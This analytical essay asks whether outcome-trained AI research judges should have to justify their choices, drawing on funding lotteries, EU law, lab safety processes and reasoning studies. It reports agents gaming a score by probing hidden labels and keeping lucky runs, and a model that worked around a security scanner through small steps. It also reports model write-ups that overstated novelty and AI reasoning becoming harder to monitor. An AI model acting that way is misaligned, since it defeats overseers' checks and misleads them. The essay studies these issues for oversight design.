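Even perfect confidence about publication tier would apply only to what editors favour, not to the value of the research. An idea may be easy to place because it looks like many earlier papers in the same journals. Every pitch also came from a published article, so the models never had to recognise a project that failed and produced no paper.

The research direction with the highest expected value may be one that will probably fail. A direction with a 5% chance of producing something worth 100 units has an expected value of 5 units, more than a direction certain to produce 2. A well-calibrated judge would have little confidence that the first will succeed. If low confidence triggers review, the laboratory will demand explanations for projects like the first and approve safer ones without any.

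A judge trained on results could instead estimate a proposal's expected value and how uncertain that estimate is. The laboratory could then approve a cheap long shot because its estimated value was high, even if success was unlikely. Gong and colleagues' figures don't show whether a judge can make such estimates well.

### Rules that already depend on stakes

European law already requires explanations for certain high-stakes decisions. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out one such rule from the EU's AI Act. The rule applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

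Lawmakers decided in advance where the right to an explanation applies by listing high-risk uses, such as hiring. They excluded one category on that list and allowed further exceptions under EU or national law. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, the right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and an equivalent right already exists under the EU's data protection law.

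Article 86 is only a partial model for research. It gives people a right to an explanation after a decision has affected them, and the decision can stand even if the explanation doesn't convince them. A requirement to explain research proposals would instead stop a project before it began if the explanation was unconvincing. A laboratory's choice of its next experiment would also rarely affect an identifiable person in the way the article describes.

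OpenAI's rules for its own models are closer, because the rules can stop work. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's development into research, use by staff and release to the public. OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each new stage, as 日本時事新聞 reports. The move to staff use matters because a previously isolated model gains access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before release, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations, and outside testers examine its most capable models.

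OpenAI has also used smaller training runs to decide whether a larger one should go ahead. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described holding back the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence about alignment from smaller runs and evaluations. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

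A laboratory could require a safety case, which argues that work is safe enough to do, without also requiring an argument that the work will succeed. Even if nobody can explain why the judge rates a direction highly, people can usually say what the work would involve, what equipment and access it would need, and what could go wrong. Requiring only a safety case would allow many more non-obvious bets than also requiring researchers to explain why the work is promising. This approach works less well when the discovery itself would be dangerous, because reviewers then have to imagine what success would look like.

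### Golden tickets and lotteries

Some research funders have tried to fund proposals without requiring everyone to agree on them, for example by giving a reviewer a golden ticket to fund one proposal per round whatever the rest of the panel thinks. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, distinguishes two versions. In one, reviewers use the ticket before hearing other opinions, so they may waste it on a proposal that would have won anyway. In the other, they wait for the panel discussion and can avoid that, but they may be afraid to use the ticket once they learn that everyone else dislikes the idea.

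The Danish Villum Foundation uses golden tickets in its Villum Experiment programme. The foundation explains in *Villum Experiment 2025* that panels that decide by consensus may exclude breakthrough ideas that at first seem unripe, risky or naive. According to its *Villum Experiment selection process*, three members of a 21-person panel independently rate each anonymous application. Each reviewer also has one golden ticket, a decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one.

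According to another description of the programme, the Villum Foundation lets each reviewer flag one idea, which the board can reject only with strong arguments. This makes people justify a refusal instead of a proposal. A laboratory could similarly let reviewers reject its judge's top pick only if they named a specific fault, such as a false assumption or a result that was already published.

Nobody has good measurements of what golden tickets achieve. Feliciani expects that funders will need many years to collect enough cases, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose 30% of golden-ticket projects succeed, compared with 20% of ordinary ones. A study would need about 290 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If all 21 Villum reviewers used their vote every year on a proposal that would otherwise have lost, collecting 290 golden-ticket projects would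 take about 14 years.

The available evidence on the Villum Experiment programme is mostly about how researchers experience it. Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions* describes interviews with 24 grant recipients, who found mainstream funding conservative and controlling. However, they had all won grants, and they may have benefited more from anonymous review than from decisive votes.

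#### The Austrian lottery

There is more evidence on partial lotteries. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme pays for risky early-stage research and had funded 107 of 1,135 applications by 2025. As Vingre and colleagues describe it, the selection works like this:

1. Two members of the fund's board score each anonymous application on its potential to transform a field and on the suitability of its approach.
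2. An international jury concentrates on the applications with the best scores, though its members can also pick out others.
3. The jury recommends some for immediate funding and puts others into a pool it considers worth funding.
4. The board draws roughly as many winners at random from the pool as it funds outright.

The lottery seems to have changed who won. Applicants with a record of novel work that combined distant fields had a better chance under it, and their past citations mattered less. Few applications reached the pool, so Vingre and colleagues treat this as an indication of the effect, not a precise estimate.

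After winning a grant, researchers produced more novel work relative to unfunded applicants. Their citation results also varied more than those in the fund's main programme, as one would expect from riskier projects. About a fifth of the winners who answered a survey said their original approach had failed, although Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, puts the share at about a quarter. Nearly two-thirds said their projects had produced valuable insights even when the initial hypotheses were not supported.

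These later results can't show the effect of the lottery alone, because the programme also uses anonymous applications, small grants and an explicit promise to tolerate failure. The lottery also didn't remove the need for reasons. Vingre points out that applicants still had to convince reviewers that their idea was plausible. The draw only spared the jury from ranking good proposals it found hard to tell apart. A proposal that an outcome-trained judge picked without explanation might never have entered the draw.

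Both methods suggest ways to limit the reviewers' veto, but neither has been used to test what happens when a funder backs a direction that comes with no good argument. A laboratory could run that test by giving the judge its own golden ticket, to use after the review on the highest-ranked direction that the reviewers rejected. That way, the ticket would never go to a direction they were already going to fund.

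### Ways around the rule

A spending limit encourages people to divide projects. If the laboratory requires a justification above 5 units, a 30-unit project can go ahead without one as thirty 1-unit steps. This can happen without planning, since each result may suggest the next step. In an account of a model that worked around a security scanner, OpenAI warns that steps that each look acceptable can add up to an outcome nobody would approve. MONA's small steps avoid this problem only because an overseer evaluates every one.

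The laboratory could add up the spending on each line of work and require a justification once the total passed the limit. Somebody would then have to decide which steps belonged together, which is difficult when the judge gives no reasons for them. A cap on all unexplained spending is cruder but harder to evade. In the example, the judge could spend 90 units a year without explanation, however it divided them.

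#### Who decides what is high-stakes

People who want a project to go ahead have a motive to describe it as cheap and safe. A model that earns rewards for completed projects could learn to do the same, so the laboratory shouldn't let the model classify its own proposals as high-stakes or low-stakes.

Under the OpenAI framework, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. This separates advice from the final decision, but everyone involved belongs to the same organisation. The EU's list of high-risk uses is harder for a company to interpret in its own favour, but lawmakers can't easily update it when a new danger appears. A laboratory could combine the two approaches by setting fixed limits for cost and known hazards, and letting any reviewer require an explanation for a research direction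 that falls below them.

Reviewers' power to call in a research direction for an explanation must have limits, or they could use it to bring back the requirement to explain every proposal. A reviewer might have to name a possible harm before delaying a direction that takes few resources to try, and doubts about whether it would work wouldn't count.

#### Many small choices

The ninety cheap directions take 23% of the spending in the example but produce 90% of the results. People draw on those results for the next year's project ideas and use them as evidence to justify large projects. If the laboratory retrains the judge on its own outcomes, those results also make up most of the new training data. The judge could then become good at finding cheap research that works and learn little about anything else.

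Reviewers can check a random sample of choices for faults the judge misses, rather than approve every choice. If a third of the ninety low-stakes directions share a fault that a careful review would reveal, and reviewers examine nine at random, they have about a 98% chance of seeing at least one faulty direction. They could do this while the work is under way, so the check wouldn't delay it.

Checking a sample is less useful when each direction is reasonable but the collection is too narrow. To notice this, people need to read the whole list and ask which subjects and methods are missing. They can do this without the judge's reasons, and they could set aside part of the cheap-project budget for those gaps.

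#### When the best bets are expensive

This view has the most trouble with research directions that are both unusual and expensive. Selective review doesn't protect them, because they face the same reviewers as they would if every proposal needed a justification. The evidence from the lottery doesn't help much either, because 1000 Ideas gives small grants, nominally at most €175,000. Vingre and colleagues recommend keeping the programme separate partly because they expect larger budgets and longer projects to make selection cautious again.

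A small pilot can sometimes provide the argument that a large project lacks. Suppose one in ten of the judge's unusual 30-unit picks is good, and a 1-unit pilot gives an encouraging result for 80% of the good picks and 20% of the bad ones. An encouraging result then raises the chance that a pick is good from 10% to about 31%, and reviewers can examine that result instead of a hunch.

The savings from running pilots first can be large. Funding ten such picks outright costs 300 units and finds one good direction on average. Piloting all ten and funding only those with encouraging results costs about 88 units and finds 0.8 on average. This lowers the cost per good direction from 300 units to about 110, and the judge never has to explain why it chose the ten.

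For some research directions, no pilot would be informative. A small training run won't show an effect that appears only in the largest models, and a one-year trial can't show that a treatment works if it takes ten years to work. In those cases the laboratory has to persuade its reviewers, overrule them or give up the direction. If it overruled them once a year by letting the judge use its golden ticket on a 30-unit project, it would risk about 8% of its budget on a choice that nobody could justify.

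## Does putting reasons into words make judgments of research ideas worse?

Requiring a judge to write down its reasons could make it choose worse. The laboratory would then lose good research directions even if reviewers accepted everything the judge proposed.

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict. Gong and colleagues found that models trained to reason in words before rating a research pitch did much worse than models trained to give only the rating. Tong and colleagues trained a judge model that always reasons in words, and it predicted citations slightly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model.

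### Rating pitches with and without reasoning

Most of Gong and colleagues' trained models answer with a single word that names a pitch's tier: exceptional, strong, fair or limited. During training, each update raised the probability the model gave to the correct tier for a pitch. For a new pitch, the researchers took the most probable of the four words as the model's answer.

They also trained two models to write out their reasoning and then name a tier. An answer earned 1 point for the correct tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and 0 for any other. It also earned 0 if the reasoning pointed to one tier and the final answer named another. When a model kept failing on a pitch, the researchers gave it hints based on the correct answer, but only during training.

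The results for 120 management pitches were:

| Who judged | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading general models, on average | 31.1% |
| Models trained to reason first | 40.3% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members, without ties | 41.6% |
| Four models trained to give only the tier | 55.0% to 59.2% |

Gong and colleagues think the reasoning models did worse because judging ideas is a tacit skill, which a model learns better from examples than from arguments. They point out that the reasoning models did nearly as well as the others when their reasoning matched their final answer, and very badly when it didn't. But a model's reasoning is more likely to contradict its answer on a hard pitch, so the model might have got those pitches wrong even without writing out its reasoning.

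A gap of 15 to 19 points is probably too large to be luck, even with only 120 pitches. But the two groups of models differed in more than whether they wrote out their reasoning. The reasoning models started from different versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, and learned from rewards for their own attempts, while the other models learned directly from the correct labels.

The researchers also scored the two groups differently. They averaged the reasoning models' accuracy over eight randomly sampled answers per pitch, but took only the most probable answer from the other models. If a model gives the correct tier a 50% probability on every pitch and divides the rest among the other three tiers, its most probable answer is always right, but its sampled answers are right only half the time.

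The partial credit for neighbouring tiers could also have lowered accuracy. Suppose a model assigns a pitch a 38% chance of being exceptional, 30% of being strong, 27% of being fair and 5% of being limited. "Exceptional" is most likely to be correct, but it averages 0.38 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.47 points, while "strong" averages 0.30 + 0.3 × (0.38 + 0.27) = 0.495. Training on this reward therefore favours "strong", although the final test gave no credit for neighbouring tiers.

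#### The same model with reasoning on and off

Gong and colleagues made a closer comparison using GPT-5.5, which they didn't train. They ran it on 1,520 pitches from eight fields, first with reasoning switched off and then with it set to high. It was right 32.3% of the time without reasoning and 31.2% with it. A majority vote over the eight attempts with reasoning also did slightly worse than the answer without reasoning.

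About half of that small difference comes from management, which supplied only 8% of the pitches. GPT-5.5's accuracy on management pitches fell from 34.2% to 27.1%. Its accuracy across the other seven fields combined fell by about 0.7 points, though it rose slightly in two of them, political science and business and finance.

This is good evidence that reasoning did not help GPT-5.5 with the task, but weak evidence that reasoning does harm, because the model was close to guessing with or without it and had little accuracy to lose. GPT-5.5 lacked experience of where the lines between tiers fall in each field, and it couldn't work that out by thinking for longer.

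The editors' 41.6% score doesn't help answer the question either. They rated each pitch and reported their confidence and their familiarity with the topic, but the survey didn't require them to give reasons. A typical editor spent about two minutes on each pitch. The score therefore measures quick judgment, and there was no comparison group of editors who had to explain their ratings.

### Predicting citations with reasoning

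Tong and colleagues' judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons about them, and then answers A or B. The researchers trained it on 720,341 pairs. It made eight attempts at each pair, and the reward for each attempt depended only on its final answer.

In one example, the judge compared two AI papers published a week apart. It considered their dates, topics and practical relevance, then correctly chose the one on optimisation, on the grounds that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer than methods for producing training data. The argument is plausible but general enough to fit many pairs of papers.

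The most accurate judge started from Qwen3-30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters. These were its results:

| Model | 1,000 test pairs | 904 pairs of papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81.6% | Not reported |

The judge trained on papers published through 2024, so the last column shows that it could predict preferences about later work. It beat GPT-5.4 Thinking by only 11 pairs in 1,000, and it did worse on computer science, with 83.5% to GPT-5.4 Thinking's 87.5%.

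The test pairs were also fairly easy. In the main test, the more cited paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. A laboratory choosing between its two best proposals would usually face a harder choice.

Tong and colleagues checked what the judge had learned by comparing papers by the same computer scientist and papers on very similar topics. They also trained versions on computer science alone and tested them on other fields. The trained judges still beat the untrained ones. But the researchers don't report results for a version that learned from the same pairs without writing reasons.

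Without that control, the rise from 69.7% to 82.7% measures the effect of training, since the model wrote out its reasoning both before and after. A judge can learn a lot about citations while reasoning in words, but it might have learned either more or less by answering directly.

Mule and colleagues' experiment gives a small hint that written reasoning may add little. In one run, their judge model stopped reasoning during training, which would be less likely if reasoning led to many more right answers. However, the run doesn't measure how much the reasoning affected accuracy.

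### Why the percentages don't compare

Tong and colleagues' 82.7% looks much better than Gong and colleagues' 59.2%, but they measured different things:

| | Gong and colleagues | Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Prestige of the journal | Which paper had more citations |
| Task | Choose one of four tiers | Choose one of two papers |
| Fields in this comparison | Management | Computer science, mathematics, physics and others |
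| What the judge reads | A pitch without methods or results | A title and abstract, which may include results |
| Examples for training | 4,479 | 720,341 |
| Training without reasoning | Learning the correct label | None |
| Training with reasoning | Rewards, with some credit for neighbouring tiers | Rewards for the right answer only |

The test format alone can change a model's score substantially. Gong and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give only a pitch's tier, then asked it which of two pitches came from the better tier. It was right on 84.3% of 300 pairs, although it had placed only 55.0% of single pitches in the correct tier. GPT-4.1 was already right on 76.0% of pairs before this training.

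The leading reasoning models improved just as sharply, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 38.8% on single pitches and 77.3% on pairs. These models can often pick the better of two pitches but don't place the boundaries between tiers where the field does. Six of the eleven never rated any pitch "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier. The editors, too, broadly agreed on which pitches were better but hardly at all on exact tiers.

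Comparing pairs is the more relevant test for a laboratory that ranks proposals. On that test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which reasoned at length, got 78.7%, and the trained GPT-4.1, which wrote no reasons, was less than 6 points away. But only GPT-4.1 had been trained on journal tiers, so we can't infer much about the effect of reasoning from this gap.

Tong and colleagues, like Mule and colleagues, counted a judgment as correct only if the judge chose the right paper whichever came first, so a judge that always picked the first paper would score zero. The smallest model they tried scored 5.3% before training, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, and 61.9% afterwards. Much of that rise must come from learning to ignore the order of the papers, which has nothing to do with scientific judgment.

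The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. A reward reflects only whether a long answer ended well, so a model needs many attempts to discover which parts were useful. Tong and colleagues had about 160 times as many examples as Gong and colleagues had for management, and their judges kept improving with more data. Gong and colleagues' reasoning models may have had too few examples to learn from.

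### Reasons before the verdict, or after it

A language model writes one token at a time, and everything it has already written can affect what it writes next. The order of the reasons and the verdict therefore matters. Let x be the proposal, z the written reasons and y the verdict. If the model writes its reasons first, the probability of a verdict is

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

The sum is over every set of reasons the model might write, and each set can make the verdict more or less accurate.

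Suppose a judge that gives only a verdict is right 60% of the time. When it writes reasons first, something easy to describe, such as a fashionable topic, distracts it on 40% of proposals, and it is right on only 45% of those. If it is still right on 60% of the others, its overall accuracy falls to 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 45% = 54%. If writing reasons instead helped it notice flaws it would have missed, and raised its accuracy on those proposals to 75%, its overall accuracy would rise to 66%.

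If the judge gives its verdict first, it draws y from P(y | x) and then writes reasons that depend on both x and y. Because the verdict is already fixed, the reasons can't affect how often the judge is right, whether they are good, bad or missing.

This guarantee holds only if the judge cannot change its verdict after writing the reasons and the laboratory does not train the judge to write better reasons. Such training adjusts the same network that produces the verdicts, so it could change the verdicts too. A laboratory can avoid this by having a separate model write the reasons, as in Kim and Lee's system of a solver and a translator.

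A drawback of fixing the verdict before the explanation is that the judge would have to keep defending a bad proposal even if it found, halfway through, that someone had already tried the method without success. The laboratory could let the judge add a warning without changing its verdict, and leave the reviewers to decide how to respond.

Reviewers can still get most of what they want if the judge gives its verdict before its reasons. They can check whether a cited result exists or a sample is large enough either way. Reasons given after the verdict are poor evidence of why the judge chose it, but the loan experiment in the MONA paper showed that reasons given beforehand aren't reliable evidence of that either.

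### Models that need less written working

Asking for the verdict first would make it worse if the judge needed to work through the problem in writing to reach a good one. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing lets it carry out longer chains of steps. But recent models can do much more than earlier ones before they write anything.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One sign is that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested could solve only problems that would take such students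 about 6 minutes at most.

Other estimates also show a sudden improvement. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to compare models with people. Without a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before answering, GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of the questions that models could answer half the time had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

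*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the newer model's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes on most of the same benchmarks. The researchers had earlier expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate is rough because GPT-6 Astra got nearly everything right on many of the tests.

The trend may continue as models improve generally. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links reasoning without a written chain of thought to lower perplexity (better text prediction) and to some changes in how developers build models.

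These results mean that less is lost by asking a judge for its verdict before its reasons. They don't show that writing out reasons makes judgments worse, and most of them concern questions with a definite answer. Nobody knows whether a model that can solve a competition problem without writing out its reasoning can weigh a research proposal equally well that way.

They also make the order of the text a less reliable guide to the order of the thinking. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of work without writing may choose a proposal before it writes anything, then write reasons that have no effect on the choice. Those reasons would not make its judgment worse, but a reviewer would learn nothing about that judgment from them.

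### What happens when people explain themselves

Gong and colleagues support their interpretation with a psychology experiment. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. Trained tasters for *Consumer Reports* had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others filled in an unrelated questionnaire.

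The ratings of students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who gave reasons. Wilson and Schooler argue that people write down whatever is easy to put into words, which may have little to do with how good the jam is, and then change their opinion to fit. In a second experiment, students who analysed their choice of college courses were less likely to pick the ones that earlier students had rated highly.

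The jam experiment was small, and the students were amateurs judging something they normally judge by taste. Research proposals have features, such as sample size, that reviewers can argue about in a way they can't argue about flavour.

Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler found a related effect, which has been tested in a larger replication. In their experiment, people who described a bank robber they had seen in a video were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a line-up. Many laboratories repeated the experiment for a *Registered Replication Report* coordinated by Alogna and colleagues (2014). The drop was only 4 points when people wrote the description straight after the video, but 16 points when they wrote it 20 minutes later, shortly before the line-up. So putting a judgment into words can do real harm, but how much depends on details of the experiment.

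The effect also depends on the task. In *When Does Explicit Reasoning Impair Decision Making?* (2000), McMackin and Slovic found that writing down reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements but better at estimating uncertain facts. Choosing research involves both kinds of judgment. Working out whether an experiment could detect an effect takes analysis, while sensing that an odd result deserves attention is closer to judging an advertisement.

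Language models show a similar pattern. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu et al., 2025) tested models on six tasks that people do worse when they deliberate. Written reasoning clearly lowered the models' accuracy on three, including face recognition, and had mixed effects on the other three. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2025) reviewed more than 100 papers and found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic. These results make Gong and colleagues' interpretation plausible, though neither study was about judgments of research ideas.

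#### Answering for the method or for the result

People who must explain their decisions know that somebody will judge the explanation. Psychologists call this "process accountability" because people answer for how they reached a decision, whereas under "outcome accountability" they answer for whether they were right.

In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for their methods (process accountability), their results (outcome accountability), both or neither. Forecasters held accountable for their results were more accurate than those held accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time. But all three accountable groups did better than the group with no accountability.

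Forecasters who were accountable for both their methods and their results also did well, and were more accurate than those accountable only for their methods. Process accountability led people to share their knowledge more effectively, which made others who saw their work more accurate. This is encouraging for a laboratory that wants to keep rewarding its judge for results while asking for reasons that other people can use.

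The tournament's questions resolved within months, so forecasters accountable for outcomes soon found out how they had done. A researcher may wait years for results, and the advantage of outcome accountability could be much smaller with that delay.

*The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (De Langhe and colleagues, 2011) suggests why accountability for methods might help with some proposals and not others. Participants learned to predict an outcome from several clues. When each clue added separately to the answer, those who had to explain their method did better than those who were accountable for their results, but this advantage disappeared when the answer depended on how the clues combined.

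The value of research often depends on how factors combine. An unlikely hypothesis may be well worth testing if the test takes an afternoon, but not if it takes five years. People who score likelihood and testing time separately and add the scores can miss this, and separate scores are easier to defend to a reviewer. However, de Langhe and colleagues found only that explaining stopped helping on the harder tasks, not that it made judgments worse.

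### An experiment that would answer the question

The question is easy to test because both teams have made their code public and trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B. Tong and colleagues' version, which writes out its reasoning, scored 77.3% on their main test. Another team could train Qwen3-4B on the same 720,341 pairs to answer A or B without any reasoning, and see whether it beats that score.

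A full experiment would keep the starting model, the examples, the labels and the reward the same, and change only what the judge writes:

1. The judge gives only a verdict.
2. The judge writes reasons and then a verdict.
3. The judge gives a verdict and then writes reasons, with training that rewards only the verdict.
4. The judge writes irrelevant text of the same length and then a verdict.

The version with irrelevant text separates the effect of the reasons from the effect of the extra computation. If it did as well as the version with real reasons, the judge's gain would have come from the extra computation, not from the content of the reasons. The version that writes reasons after its verdict tests whether training one network to do both jobs changes its verdicts. If the team instead froze the verdict-only judge and had another model add the reasons, they would know the accuracy in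 advance, because the verdicts would stay the same.

All four versions should learn from rewards, since one-word answers can be rewarded as easily as long ones. The team could then add a fifth version that learns directly from the labels, which would show how much of Gong and colleagues' gap came from the training method. They would also have to score every version the same way. For the version that reasons first, they could average its probabilities for A and B over many sets of reasons, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single set.

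The team could test whether the written reasons affect the verdict by replacing them with reasons the judge wrote on another attempt, in favour of the other paper. If the verdict rarely changed, the judge would not be relying on what it wrote.

The number of examples determines how small a difference the test can reliably detect. Suppose only one of the two versions of the judge is right on a fifth of the pairs. With 120 examples, the number Gong and colleagues had for management, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about 11 percentage points. Having the same chance of detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,700 examples. Enough data already exist, since Tong and colleagues drew their main test from a pool of 8,830 pairs.

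The team should repeat the experiment with journal tiers and with results such as benchmark scores, because reasons might help a judge predict one outcome but not another. They should also compare the proposals each version ranks highest, since a laboratory would fund those.

A laboratory that already uses a judge could begin with a simpler version. It would record the judge's verdict on every proposal, ask for reasons, and then ask for a second verdict. Once results came in, it could count how often each verdict was right on the proposals where the two differed. If the second verdicts were worse, the laboratory could keep asking for reasons but act on the first verdicts.

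## Do outcome-trained judges pick unusual ideas that reviewers would reject?

An explanation requirement makes a laboratory lose a good, non-obvious idea only if the judge ranks the idea highly and reviewers reject it after reading the best case for it. Researchers have nearly always studied these two conditions separately.

### Successes that researchers didn't expect

Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment is the best-known case of AI agents succeeding where experts expected failure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a small, unreliable "teacher" model and asked them to train a stronger "student" using only the teacher's labels. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

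PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000, compared with the researchers' own 0.23.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe several of the agents' methods, most of which they found simple and intuitive. One, which scored 0.93, searched the student's internal states, without using labels, for a pattern that separated true from false answers. It gave more weight to the teacher's labels that matched this pattern. It then made small random changes to the student and favoured those that made its answers confident and kept them consistent when the order of the two replies was swapped. The method they called "alien" kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the way the student already grouped similar examples.

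An idea can succeed unexpectedly even when experts judged its chances correctly. Reviewers who give each of 200 ideas a 5% chance of success expect any given idea to fail, but they also expect about ten of the 200 to succeed. To show that the reviewers were wrong, someone would have to record their predictions beforehand and count how often the ideas they rated unpromising succeeded. The researchers don't report such a count.

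They also understood the ideas once they saw them, and understanding and checking a method took them far less time than inventing it would have. A written case might therefore have persuaded them to fund some of the directions they doubted. They expect methods to become harder to understand if developers keep training agents only on outcomes, and they suggest training the agents to be legible as well.

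The agents didn't need good judgment to find these methods, because they could try so many. They did better when the researchers started each agent in a different broad direction. Otherwise, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wonder whether this kind of research needs taste at all, or only diverse ideas.

#### Unexpected ways to cheat

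The researchers also failed to predict how the agents would game the score. On mathematics problems, the agents ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer, which was usually right. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. The agents also uncovered correct labels by changing one prediction, resubmitting the whole set and checking whether the score rose. Some tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it.

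A judge that learns from the scores alone will favour hacks as well as discoveries. Tests on new data help distinguish them. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the result improved by half a point, which could have been chance.

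### Choosing before anyone runs the experiment

Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether a model could judge which of two AI research ideas was better without trying either. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of published ideas and gave it a tool that searched for related papers. It picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. The general-purpose models of the time did no better than chance, even with the same search tool.

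On the 45 pairs that experts also judged, the system was right on 29 and the expert panels on 22, so the system was right on at least seven pairs that the panels got wrong. It must also have been right on at least 59% of the pairs that only one of them got right. This is the best available evidence that an outcome-trained judge can be right when experts disagree with it, but it comes from a few dozen pairs.

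Some of the system's advantage may have come from being less swayed by mathematical complexity. Wen, Si and colleagues selected pairs where the more mathematically complex idea had done worse. The experts often chose the wrong idea in these pairs, while the system did not. Giving reviewers a veto wouldn't remove that advantage. If the judge ranks a plain method above an elegant one, reviewers may find the plain method dull, but it could be easy to justify.

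The system also slightly favored novel ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues had a language model suggest hundreds of features that might influence the system's choices. One was reliance on new conceptual frameworks for how models learn and transfer knowledge. The system was right 81.6% of the time when the idea that relied more on such frameworks had won, but only 61.2% when that idea had lost. The gap was smaller for new model architectures, at 81.2% against 73.5%.

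But both ideas in each pair came from papers at leading conferences, so someone had thought each idea worth testing and reviewers had accepted the paper. Ideas that no reviewer would support rarely appear in such papers, so the system had little chance to learn which of those ideas would work. What it learned may or may not apply to them.

In a small test, the system predicted whether each of 33 new, unpublished ideas, some from an AI and some from researchers, would beat an existing method. It was right about 21. Guessing would get 16 or 17 right on average, so this could be luck. Always predicting that the existing method would win would also score well if most of the new ideas failed.

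The most accurate judges don't give reasons. When Wen, Si and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on reasoning it had written itself, its accuracy was only 48%. They suspect the reasoning was unsound, because GPT-4.1 was close to guessing when it wrote that reasoning. Mule and colleagues also trained a version of their model to name only the winner, and it was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 71.35% for the version that reasons first. The training methods differed, so these results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. But a laboratory that used the most accurate version would need another source of reasons for its unusual picks.

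### Signs that models prefer familiar ideas

Other tests suggest that AI systems stay close to what people have already done. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own work in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may judge poorly.

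A month earlier, Epoch AI had tested originality more directly by giving Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing each to invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently by copying earlier methods, got 15% of the paper's gains after an adjustment for its slower training. Both models' write-ups exaggerated how new their methods were, so reviewers who read them might have thought they were approving something unusual.

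*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two runs in which agents gave up their most ambitious targets within a day. When they received negative feedback, they added caveats and carried on in unpromising directions.

These were general models, not trained on outcomes to choose between research ideas. They also had to invent an idea and carry it out, which is harder than recognising someone else's good idea. So the tests are better evidence of whether today's models will propose non-obvious ideas than of whether an outcome-trained judge would pick one from a list.

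#### Better results from ordinary methods

Agents can beat experts without using unusual ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents look for ways to train out ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of them, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150.

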